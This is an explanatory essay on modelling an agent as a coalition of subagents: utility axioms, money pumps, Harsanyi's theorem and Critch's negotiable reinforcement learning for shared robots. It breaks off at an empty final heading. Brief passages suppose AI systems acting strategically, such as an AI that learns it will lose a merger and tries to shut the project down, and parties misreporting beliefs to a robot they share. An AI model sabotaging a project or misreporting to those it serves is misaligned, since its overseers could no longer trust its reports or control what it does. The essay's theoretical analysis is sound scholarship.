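# Modelling one agent as a coalition of subagents with different goals

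## What it means to treat one agent as several

People often have conflicting goals, and a machine with more than one objective can too. Decision theory usually models an agent by putting everything it wants on a single scale and having it choose the option that scores highest. Another model treats the agent as a coalition of subagents, each with its own goals and sometimes its own beliefs, that decide together what the agent does. The coalition's behavior depends on whether the subagents bargain, vote, bet or trade. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have used such models to think about smokers who cannot quit, robots with two owners and, more recently, language models.

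Suppose Ana wants both to get fit and to learn the piano, but on her free Saturdays she has time only to hike or to practise. We can model her as two subagents, Exercise and Music, each with a utility function that gives every outcome a number for how much the subagent wants it. Exercise gives 10 to a hike in dry weather, 4 to a hike in the rain and 0 to a day at the piano. Music gives 6 to a day at the piano, whatever the weather, and 0 to any hike.

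To describe Ana with one utility function, we need an exchange rate between fitness and music. Suppose a point of one is worth a point of the other. Then a dry hike scores 10, a day at the piano 6 and a wet hike 4, so she hikes when it is dry and plays when it is wet. The exchange rate settles the conflict, so Ana no longer has any reason to feel torn on a wet Saturday.

### Plans, weights and waste

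An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability, and an expected-utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose dry and wet Saturdays are equally likely and Ana looks out of the window before she decides. Both subagents have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before Ana observes anything. A policy is a plan that specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. Ana makes one observation with two possible values, then chooses between two actions, so she has four possible policies.

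| Policy | Expected utility for Exercise | Expected utility for Music |
|---|---|---|
| Always hike | 7 | 0 |
| Always practise | 0 | 6 |
| Hike if dry, practise if wet | 5 | 3 |
| Practise if dry, hike if wet | 2 | 3 |

Practising on dry days and hiking on wet ones is wasteful, because the opposite plan gives Music the same 3 and gives Exercise 5 instead of 2. The other three policies are all Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one subagent better off without making another worse off. That includes always hiking, which gives Music nothing. Critch (2017) makes the same point about nations in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. A policy that serves one player and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal, but nobody would expect two countries to agree to it.

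A coalition can pick among the efficient policies by giving each subagent a weight, the number that multiplies its expected utility in the coalition's decisions. With weights of one half each, hiking only when dry scores 4, ahead of 3.5 for always hiking and 3 for always practising. Push the weight on Exercise above 0.6 and Ana always hikes; let it fall below 0.375 and she never does. (Harsanyi's theorem, which comes next, gives conditions under which a group's choices must take this weighted form.)

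### The four axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive these numbers from an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), their theorem rests on four axioms.

Completeness requires the agent, for every pair of lotteries, to prefer one or rank them equal. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that, given a bad, a middling and a good option, the agent likes some lottery between the bad and the good exactly as much as getting the middling one for certain. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two lotteries does not change which of them the agent prefers.

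Many people who think they would never risk death for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. This example, from the encyclopedia's entry, answers an objection that makes continuity look wrong to many people at first.

Independence is more disputed. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In the first, you can have $2,400 for certain, or a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can have a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. If you picture each option as 100 lottery tickets, the two choices differ only in 66 of them, which pay $2,400 under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in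 the second. Independence requires you to ignore those 66 tickets because they don't depend on which option you take. No utility function for money fits both answers, yet many people who give them don't regret it.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof also shows where a number like Exercise's 4 comes from. On a scale where a dry hike is 10 and a day indoors is 0, a wet hike gets a 4 if having it for certain is exactly as good to Exercise as a 40% chance of a dry hike and a 60% chance of a day indoors.

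The choice of 10 and 0 was arbitrary. Any other pair would do as long as the better outcome gets the larger number, so the theorem gives no way to compare the strength of one subagent's wants with another's. Doubling all of Exercise's numbers leaves its preferences unchanged, but with equal weights Ana now hikes in the rain as well. Choosing the weights therefore requires a judgement about how much each subagent's wants should count, which the axioms do not supply.

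### Coherence

Decision theorists call an agent coherent, roughly, if it does not undermine its own goals. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) gives the usual test, which is that a coherent agent never picks a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A coherent agent also never makes a series of trades that it welcomes individually but that together guarantee a loss. Ana's plan of hiking only in the rain fails the test, since hiking only when it is dry is better for Exercise and no worse for Music.

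*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a more expensive failure, set in 1955. A job candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays more, prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because of the higher rank, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one, again because of the rank. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

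A candidate with any foresight would stop after the first swap, so this version doesn't prove much. Gustafsson has a better one. The dean first offers to let the candidate pay a small fee to keep the full professorship for good. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post for free, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post for free. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer, the candidate would choose the assistant post over the full professorship. The middle offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the candidate would choose associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship less a fee and the associate post, so the candidate pays the fee, even though turning down all three offers would have kept the same job for free.

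A coalition can have cyclic preferences even when each subagent's preferences are coherent. For example, one subagent might rank three options A, B, C, a second B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. If they decide by majority, the coalition prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

Examples like these motivate the argument that competent agents must end up with one utility function. Violating an axiom exposes an agent to foreseeable losses, which a capable agent would avoid. A capable agent therefore satisfies the axioms and, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, acts as if it maximised a single function. If this argument is right, any coalition good enough at avoiding waste would be outwardly indistinguishable from an agent with no subagents.

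The argument is often overstated. As Thornley points out, the theorem contains nothing about trades or losses. Getting from the threat of losses to the axioms takes a separate argument with its own assumptions. Gustafsson thinks such arguments succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, and nearly succeed for continuity. Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails, and Gustafsson's other arguments assume completeness. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more precisely and offers a proof that it is false. The case against cyclic preferences seems solid enough. It is much less clear that an agent must rank every pair of options, and a coalition whose members disagree might not.

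### Minsky, Schelling and Ainslie

At the end of the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert built a robot at MIT that copied towers of children's blocks. According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), they found that no single method was adequate even for this task, and the working robot ran on hundreds of small programs. Minsky extended this idea to minds, proposing in the *Prologue* to his book *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small agents, "each mindless by itself".

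These agents can conflict. In the section *Conflict*, a child has an agent called Builder that wants to make a tower taller and one called Wrecker that thinks it is tall enough to smash. Minsky supposes that a long dispute weakens the agent above them both, Play-with-Blocks, and, if it continues, the agent above that, until Eat or Sleep takes over. This illustrates how a child might lose interest in a toy. But Singh warns against reading the society as a human community, because each agent is so specialised. Builder has no beliefs about Wrecker and could not bargain with it. Most later theory uses much more capable subagents.

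The economist Thomas Schelling spent years studying bargaining between hostile states before he turned to people who bargain with themselves. Schelling (1980) collected their tricks, such as putting the alarm clock on the far side of the room, setting a watch fast, or having the office canteen take lunch orders only at 9:30, when nobody is hungry yet. A person with a single utility function would have no use for these tricks. She would get up if that were best, and if staying in bed were best, she would have no reason to make it harder. Putting the clock across the room makes sense for someone who expects part of themselves to oppose getting up in the morning.

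In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a person as a set of lasting interests that want rewards at different times and deal with one another in what he calls "limited warfare". For example, a person may want today to be sober tomorrow night, but want to get drunk when tomorrow night comes. At neither time does she want to become an alcoholic, and that shared aim gives the two interests something to bargain over. Economists have since developed formal versions. Some pair a patient long-run self with a series of short-run selves who care only about the present, and others put an executive in charge of a "hot" self and a "cold" one.

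### Description, anatomy and design

Calling Ana a coalition of Exercise and Music may be no more than a way to describe what she does. In a lecture printed in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*, Schelling described people who behave as if two selves took turns in command, but he declined to say whether there really are two. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, similarly calls something an agent made of agents where it is useful to model both the whole and the parts as having beliefs and goals. A corporation meets this test, but a crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't.

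Minsky and Papert meant something stronger. In an unpublished 1976 draft quoted by Singh, they claimed that the conversations people have with themselves really happen and that the participants "really 'exist'". This is a claim about what is inside the head, so testing it requires looking at the parts. Predicting someone's behaviour well is not enough, because very different machinery can produce the same behaviour.

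Critch's paper is about two parties with different goals who are considering building one machine to act for both, and what policy they should design it to follow. Such a machine may well have two utility functions written into it, whether or not people have two.

### From two people to one head

Several theorems in this field, including Critch's, concern separate people who share a machine. His examples are two nations with a powerful AI system and a couple with a domestic robot. In one remark he applies the result to a single mind, suggesting that if a person acts roughly on an efficient mixture of several outlooks, a shift of weight towards one of them might feel from the inside like finding the answer to a moral question. The idea is attractive, but the theorem makes assumptions about the two parties that may not hold for two parts of one person.

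The subagents must know each other's beliefs. Critch calls this assumption critical, because bargainers who didn't know each other's beliefs would keep changing their minds as they watched each other bargain. Parts of one agent see and remember the same things, which should help, but it doesn't make them honest. Critch lists as an open problem that players may gain by misreporting what they want or believe. For example, a subagent that wants exercise could gain by exaggerating how miserable a day indoors would be.

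The subagents also need an agreement that binds them even when one of them later loses by it. Suppose Exercise and Music agree to hike only when it is dry. On a wet Saturday, Exercise gets 0 by keeping the bargain and could get 4 by breaking it. Two people who share a robot can leave enforcement to it, but Ana has no robot, and outside help is scarce. A piece on Schelling in Partisan Review (1984) observes that people cannot sentence their overeating selves to a "fat farm" against those selves' will. This is why people use alarm clocks as a weaker substitute for a contract.

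The subagents also have to last. Critch's players keep the same utility functions from the first step to the last. Schelling's selves are present only one at a time, so they "cannot sit down to talk", as the Partisan Review piece puts it. Ainslie's interests compete for survival, according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and some presumably lose. If Music would fade away after a month without practice, Exercise could simply stall for that month instead of bargaining with it.

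## Subagents that share the same beliefs

Suppose Exercise and Music meet every condition that real subagents may fail: they last, keep their agreements, are honest with each other, and agree on the chance of rain. A coalition of such subagents that wastes nothing behaves like a single agent whose utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. The economist John Harsanyi published the first version of this result in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He was thinking of societies rather than minds, and he wanted a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most total well-being.

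### Harsanyi's theorem

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) states the assumptions in a form that fits any group. The subagents and the coalition all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and the coalition is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every subagent is. The coalition's utility function is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the subagents' utility functions.

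These assumptions allow negative weights. For example, a coalition whose utility function is minus the sum of its subagents' utility functions is still indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the subagents are. Hänni excludes this case by strengthening the last assumption to require that the coalition like one lottery at least as much as another whenever every subagent does. Then no weight needs to be negative.

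*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses very little mathematics to show why the group's utility is a sum of its members' utilities, rather than a product or something else. In its example, two people are each about to get a piece of fruit. One likes apples, the other likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. They face one of two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives both people the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives the apple lover an apple and the strawberry lover a coconut, while tails gives the apple lover a coconut and the strawberry lover a strawberry. Either way, each person has a 50% chance of the fruit they like, so neither cares which gamble they face, and the group must therefore be indifferent as well.

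If the group's utility for two coconuts is set at zero, the indifference means that the group's gain from pleasing both people equals the sum of its gains from pleasing each one alone. When only one person's fruit is at stake, the group ranks the options as that person does, so its gain is that person's utility times a fixed weight.

People resist the step in which the group is indifferent between the two gambles. The first always leaves the two people equal and the second never does, so a group that valued equality for its own sake would prefer the first. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* explains the problem with this preference. The forum post is about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to give an AI acting for all of humanity the goals people would have on reflection. If the second gamble also gives both people a small enough benefit, the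 group that values equality will still choose the first, although everyone in it now prefers the second.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof relies on a tacit assumption that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for another. This is harmless for fruit, but Ana cannot hike and practise at the same time. Hänni's proof avoids this assumption by treating each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome. If the coalition's vector were not a weighted sum of the subagents' vectors and a constant vector, you could shift probability between outcomes in a way that mattered to the coalition but to none of its subagents, which the theorem's last assumption forbids. Without Harsanyi's tacit assumption, however, more than one set of weights may fit.

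Hänni doubts that the last assumption holds for human minds, since a whole mind may have preferences that it does not hold on behalf of any of its parts. For example, Ana might want to keep a promise to a friend although neither Exercise nor Music cares about it. If we added a subagent for every such preference, starting with a third one for promises, the assumption would hold whatever Ana wanted, and we would learn nothing about her from it.

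### The geometric argument

Harsanyi assumed that the coalition was coherent. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the weights from efficiency instead. Ana's four policies can be plotted on a graph with Exercise's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Music's on the vertical axis. Always hiking is at (7, 0), always practising at (0, 6), hiking only when it is dry at (5, 3), and hiking only in the rain at (2, 3). Ana can also toss a coin at the start and follow whichever policy it picks. A fair coin between always hiking and hiking only when it is dry gives (6, 1.5), the midpoint of the line between them, and biased coins give the other points on that line. With coin tosses, the achievable points fill a four-sided shape. The shape is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

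The Pareto-optimal policies form its upper-right edge, the frontier, which runs from (0, 6) to (5, 3) and then to (7, 0). Because the shape has no dents, you can lay a ruler against any point of the frontier with the whole shape on one side. All points along the ruler have the same value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ for some pair of weights, and the points behind it have less. So every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum. The converse holds if both weights are positive. (With a weight of zero on Music, the coalition might waste Music's utility when breaking ties.)

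The slope of the ruler gives the weights. At the corner (5, 3), the ruler can tilt without leaving the point, so Ana chose the same plan for any weight on Exercise between 0.375 and 0.6. At exactly 0.6, the ruler lies along the edge to (7, 0), and she is indifferent between hiking only when dry, always hiking, and any coin toss between the two.

Only the last step of the argument depends on the subagents sharing the same beliefs. If both subagents use the same probabilities, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is the expected value of one function, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. An agent that maximises this expected value is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and it can keep the same weights after every observation. If Exercise thought rain was unlikely and Music thought it was nearly certain, their expected utilities would not combine in this way.

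Suppose two agents plan to replace themselves with one, and their design is not on the Pareto frontier. Then another design would be better for one of them and no worse for the other, so they should build that instead. In the comments on *Complete Class* (abramdemski 2018), a post on the foundations of decision theory, the user cousin_it says that any Pareto-optimal merger of agents with utility functions U and V must behave like an agent with utility function aU + bV.

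### Curved and flat frontiers

Suppose Ana has a week off that she can divide as finely as she likes. Exercise gets a share x of it and Music gets the rest, and each subagent's utility is the square root of its share. The squares of the two utilities add up to one, so the frontier is a quarter of a circle. With weight w on Exercise, the coalition maximises

w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x).

At the best split, moving a minute from one subagent to the other makes no difference, so w/√x equals (1 − w)/√(1 − x). Solving for x gives Exercise a share of

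w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

A subagent with weight w gets 50% of the week when w is 0.5, about 69% when w is 0.6 and 90% when w is 0.75. Each subagent gains most from its first few hours, so the coalition gives time to both without a fairness rule. An even split is also better than tossing a coin for the whole week, because it gives each subagent a certain utility of about 0.71 rather than an expected utility of 0.5.

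Now suppose each subagent's utility equals its share of the week. The frontier becomes a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Exercise gets the whole week if its weight is even slightly above one half, and nothing if its weight is slightly below. At exactly one half, the coalition is indifferent between all splits, so even a tiny incentive could move it from an even split to giving Music nothing.

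In the linear case, both subagents can be better off in expectation with a coalition that gives one of them nothing each week, if they don't know in advance which one. Suppose that in half of all weeks, a full week of hiking is worth 2 to Exercise and a full week of practice is worth 1 to Music, and in the other half these values are reversed. A coalition with equal weights gives each week to whichever subagent gains more from it. Before they know which kind of week is coming, each subagent expects 1 from this plan, compared with 0.75 from splitting every week evenly.

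In the same thread, the user jessicata warned against reading too much into the weights. An efficient outcome can be described afterwards as maximising a weighted sum, but that doesn't mean the agents reached it by maximising one. Two subagents might reach an efficient split by bargaining, and an observer could then work out weights that fit.

It makes a difference when they bargain more than once. Suppose that utilities are square roots again, and that in half of Ana's weeks off a good piano teacher is in town, which doubles Music's utility. Exercise and Music agree to split every week so that their utilities are equal. Each split is efficient on its own, but the two together are not. The first line of this table shows what they get over both kinds of week, and the second shows what they would get by swapping the two splits.

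| Plan | Exercise's share in an ordinary week | Exercise's share in a teacher week | Average utility for Exercise | Average utility for Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal utility every week | 50% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same splits, swapped | 80% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Exercise loses nothing on average from the swap, and Music gets more time when its time is worth more. In the first plan, the implied weight on Exercise is 0.5 in an ordinary week and 0.8 in a teacher week. In the second, it is two thirds in both. So jessicata is right that bargaining needn't involve fixed weights, but subagents who bargain separately each week can waste utility over the year. To avoid this, they have to agree on a plan in advance, and an efficient plan has one set of weights. The drawback is that they are no longer equal in any particular week.

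### Paperclips and staples

In *trade or merge?* (July 2008), Dai suggested that AIs with different goals might do better to merge than to trade. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The AIs would only have to check the new AI once, while building it, whereas companies that merge have to keep monitoring whether their managers act in the owners' interest.

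Two months later, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) described a case where this fails. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or divide the universe evenly.

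Suppose a merged AI would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it pursued only that, and a 94% chance of reaching the staple goal if it pursued only that. If it gave the two goals equal weight, it would always make paperclips. The staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both AIs would do much better than they would without a merger if the merged AI chose its goal by a fair coin toss, which would give them success chances of 47.5% and 47%. In a similar example in the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, each side has only a 30% chance of winning if they fight.

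But no expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers the toss. The expected utility of a coin toss between two options is the average of their utilities, which is never higher than both. You could adjust the weights until the two goals tied exactly, but then the merged AI would be indifferent between tossing the coin and just making paperclips. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and that the standard idea of rationality does not suit agents that represent groups.

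The disputed axiom is independence, which implies that if two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite a 1967 paper by Diamond among the objections to Harsanyi based on rejecting this axiom. The researcher Scott Garrabrant later rejected it in favour of fairness.

### Tossing the coin first

The two AIs can avoid the problem by tossing the coin before they build anything. They build a paperclip maximiser on heads and a staple maximiser on tails. Either machine is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and each side has an even chance of getting the one it wants. The same method can reach any point on a flat stretch of the frontier, since each point there is a mixture of the two ends. A frontier that bends smoothly from flat to curved has no corner where the flat part ends, so cousin_it would add tie-breaking rules, such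 as "maximize U+V, break ties by maximizing U".

It is unclear whether this procedure rescues the claim that efficient coalitions are expected-utility maximisers. One participant proposed it in the comments on the CEV post. Another found it unsatisfying, objecting that the original agents choose the mixture entirely themselves and that the resulting machine does not embody what they jointly want. The first asked what it means for two agents to have joint preferences at all.

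I think the answer depends on whether the toss has happened. Before it, the pair prefers an even chance of paperclips or staples to a guarantee of either, a preference no expected-utility maximiser would have. Afterwards, the machine is a single agent with one goal.

The loser of the toss also has a reason to back out. Before the toss, the staple AI has a 47% chance under the deal and a 30% chance in a war. Once it has lost, keeping the deal gives it nothing, while a war still gives it a 30% chance. Under Dai's plan for mergers, machines can avoid this problem if both AIs transfer their assets to the new machine before it tosses the coin, because the loser then has nothing left to fight with. The result also has to be unpredictable. As a commenter on the CEV post pointed out, an agent that could study the design and learn that it was going to lose would try to shut the project down.

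Ana's subagents have no assets to hand over. If they toss a coin to decide how she spends Saturday and Exercise loses, Exercise is still there on Saturday morning and asks to toss again.

### Choosing the weights

Every point on the quarter circle is efficient, from giving Exercise the whole week to giving it none. By Harsanyi's theorem, some weights describe the coalition's choice, but the theory "sheds no light" on how to choose them, as cousin_it says of a and b.

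The scale of each subagent's utility function is arbitrary, so equal weights mean nothing until someone fixes the scales. One convention is to rescale each function so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, and then add the functions up. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) credits Brandl with a 2021 theorem that leads to this rule. For Ana, a dry hike and a day at the piano both become 1, and a wet hike becomes 0.4. She practises when it is wet and is indifferent when it is dry, which puts her exactly at the 0.375 threshold on the old scale.

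The convention also depends heavily on which outcomes you include. Suppose Exercise would give 100 to a trek in the Himalayas. If the trek counts as its best outcome, a dry hike falls to 0.1 and Ana never hikes again, even if she has no prospect of going there.

Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem needs comparisons between people. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome held that the theorem presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey held that you can derive them from it, given a social ranking that you judge to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2022 that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. On this view, the weights convert each person's utility into the group's own scale, and adding the personal utilities directly would make no more sense than adding lengths to masses. This seems right for Ana, because her choices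 can show how much Exercise counts in her decisions without showing whether Exercise wants a hike more intensely than Music wants the piano.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reports a related objection from Amartya Sen and others, who disputed Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. The utilities come from choices between gambles and need not measure well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, the sum of utilities favours two people with 5 units each over one with 10 and one with none, although the totals are equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the point. The objection does little to weaken the theorem as an account of how a coalition behaves, since a coalition that maximises a sum of square roots still maximises expected utility.

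For people whose well-being we can compare, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also require impartiality, so swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This puts everyone on the same scale with the same weight. Two people who share a robot might accept this as fair, but Ana seems to have less reason to apply it to Exercise and Music, because she may care more about the piano.

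## Subagents that disagree about the facts

Suppose Exercise puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 80% and Music puts it at 20%. Ana still looks out of the window before she decides. The table shows what each subagent expects from her four policies under its own beliefs.

| Policy | Exercise expects | Music expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always hike | 5.2 | 0 |
| Always practise | 0 | 6 |
| Hike if dry, practise if wet | 2 | 1.2 |
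| Practise if dry, hike if wet | 3.2 | 4.8 |

When the two subagents agreed about the weather, hiking only in the rain was the one policy that was not Pareto-optimal. Now that they disagree, it is Pareto-optimal, and both prefer it to hiking only when it is dry. Exercise still likes a wet hike much less than a dry one, but it expects rain, so it thinks it loses little by giving up the dry days. Music gets those days, and it values them because it expects dry weather.

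In general, an efficient coalition uses each subagent's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that subagent. Over time, it also gives more weight to the subagents whose beliefs better predicted what it has observed. Critch found this rule in 2017, and Critch and Russell restated it the same year. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) gave a short proof and tried the rule on a simulated agent in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

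Two subagents can disagree about probabilities without either being irrational. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to agents who supply their own probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of wars or financial crises in 2060, for which objective probabilities may not exist.

### The rule

Critch and Russell model each subagent's outlook as a complete decision problem, which specifies the possible states of the world, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a utility for every possible sequence of states. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process, because the agent sees the observations and not the states. The subagents must agree on which actions the coalition can take, what it might observe and how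 many steps there are, since otherwise no single policy could serve them both. They can disagree about everything else, including which states exist.

The coalition starts with weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to one. At every step it takes the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

P₁ is the probability the first subagent's prior gave to everything the coalition has observed so far. E₁ is the utility this subagent now expects if the coalition takes the action and then follows the rest of its policy. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second subagent. Both probabilities take the coalition's past actions as given, so a subagent gains weight by predicting the world, not the coalition. You find the whole policy by working backwards from the last step, because the value of an action depends on what the coalition will do later.

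According to the theorem, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it follows this rule for some pair of initial weights. It doesn't have to follow the rule in situations it never reaches. If both subagents assign the same probability to every observation, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, leaving the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose Ana starts with equal weights of 0.5. On a dry Saturday, the multiplier on Exercise's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because Exercise gave dry weather only a 20% chance. Music gave it an 80% chance, so its multiplier is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Hiking scores 0.1 × 10 = 1 and practising scores 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so she practises. On a wet Saturday the multipliers swap. Hiking scores 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and practising scores 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so she hikes.

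### Why the rule holds

The proof starts from the geometric argument, but plots each policy by the utility each subagent expects from it under its own beliefs. The subagents may disagree about the weather, but they agree about coin tosses, so the set of plotted points is still convex. Every efficient policy therefore still maximises a weighted sum of the two subagents' expected utilities, calculated before anything happens. The difficulty is that this sum now mixes two sets of probabilities.

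Critch gets around this by inventing a third decision problem. Before the first step, a biased coin that the agent never sees picks the first subagent with probability w₁ or the second with probability w₂. The world then works as the chosen subagent believes, and the payoff is that subagent's utility.

The expected payoff of a policy in the mixed problem is w₁ times what the first subagent expects from it, plus w₂ times what the second expects. This is the weighted sum from the geometric argument. An efficient policy for two subagents who disagree is therefore optimal for one imaginary agent who doesn't know which of them the coin picked.

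The rest is standard theory for single agents. By a principle due to Richard Bellman, an optimal policy makes the best choice in each situation it reaches, without regard to what it would have done in situations that didn't arise. To make that choice, the imaginary agent needs the probability that the coin picked each subagent, given what it has observed. By Bayes' rule, the probability for the first subagent is

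w₁P₁ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂).

The expected payoff of an action is this probability times E₁, plus the corresponding probability times E₂. The denominator is the same for every action, so the agent can ignore it when comparing actions. Without it, the expression is the one the rule maximises.

So on a dry Saturday, Ana acts as if there were a 20% chance both that Exercise is right about the weather and that hiking is what matters, and an 80% chance both that Music is right about the weather and that the piano is what matters.

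If a subagent has zero weight, the coalition may break ties in ways that needlessly lower that subagent's utility, which leaves a small gap in the theorem. Critch's first paper allows this because its weak definition of Pareto optimality rules out a policy only if another would make both players better off. Critch and Russell switch to the usual stricter definition, which forbids such waste, but they still allow zero weights. Requiring both initial weights to be positive closes the gap, at least in problems like theirs with finitely many states, actions and steps.

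A subagent's weight can start out positive and later fall to zero if that subagent gave zero probability to something that then happens. The coalition can ignore the subagent from then on and still be efficient by the stricter definition, because the subagent thought the situation impossible and so expected to lose nothing in it.

### A bet over a cake

In Critch and Russell's main example, Alice and Bob share a robot that can give a whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares what colour it is.

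Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and gives Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. This policy is in effect a bet, which Critch and Russell compare to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. That bet makes his birth year important to whoever has to hand over the money. Alice and Bob would each give up almost 7 points of utility to let their shared robot check the cake's colour before cutting it, although Alice would give up nothing to learn the colour of a cake that was all hers.

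A robot that starts with equal weights and follows Critch's rule makes this bet. When it sees a red cake, its weights, rescaled to add up to one, become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, sharing scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 3.

No robot with fixed weights can do the same. Suppose it puts weight r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob. Whatever the colour, giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and sharing scores 20. So Bob gets every cake if r is below 1/3, they always share if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Alice gets every cake if r is above 2/3.

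The colour can affect the robot's choice only when two options tie. At r = 1/3, sharing ties with giving Bob everything, so Alice never gets more than half a cake and expects at most 20. At r = 2/3, sharing ties with giving Alice everything, and the same limit applies to Bob. Giving everything to Alice ties with giving everything to Bob only at r = 1/2, where sharing scores higher than both. So every robot with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of its owners.

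Smaller disagreements may not be worth betting on. If Alice is only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the bet is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, so both prefer the even split. A robot that started with equal weights still raises Alice's weight to 0.6 when it sees a red cake, but it splits the cake evenly anyway, because it gives her the whole cake only if her weight is above 2/3.

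If the robot had started with a weight of 0.6 on Alice instead, a red cake would raise her weight to about 0.69 and she would get all of it. A green cake would lower her weight to 0.5 and they would share. Alice expects 26 from this plan and Bob expects 12. Alice would also expect 26 if the robot ignored the colour and tossed a suitably biased coin to choose between sharing the cake and giving her all of it, but Bob would then expect only 8.

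The result also depends on the robot's clumsy knife. If the robot could cut anywhere, and each owner's utility were the square root of their share, then with equal initial weights and each owner 60% confident in their own view, it would give Alice 69% of a red cake and 31% of a green one. Each owner would expect a utility of 0.72, slightly more than the 0.71 from an even split.

The robot has to find out what its owners believe before it can do any of this. One NIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough. Another thought that rewarding good predictions would eliminate cheating, since players would want to give the robot an accurate model of the world.

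The second reviewer seems too optimistic. In the original example, the robot can only halve the cake or give it away whole, and the initial weights are equal. Suppose Alice is 80% sure the cake is red and Bob thinks red and green are equally likely. If both tell the truth, they share a red cake, but Bob gets all of a green one, because sharing it scores 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.5) × 20 = 7 and giving it to him scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5. Alice therefore expects 0.8 × 20 = 16. If she claims to be only 70% sure, sharing a green cake scores 8, so she gets half of it. She still gets half of a red cake, so she receives 20 whatever the colour.

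### Does the coalition have one utility function?

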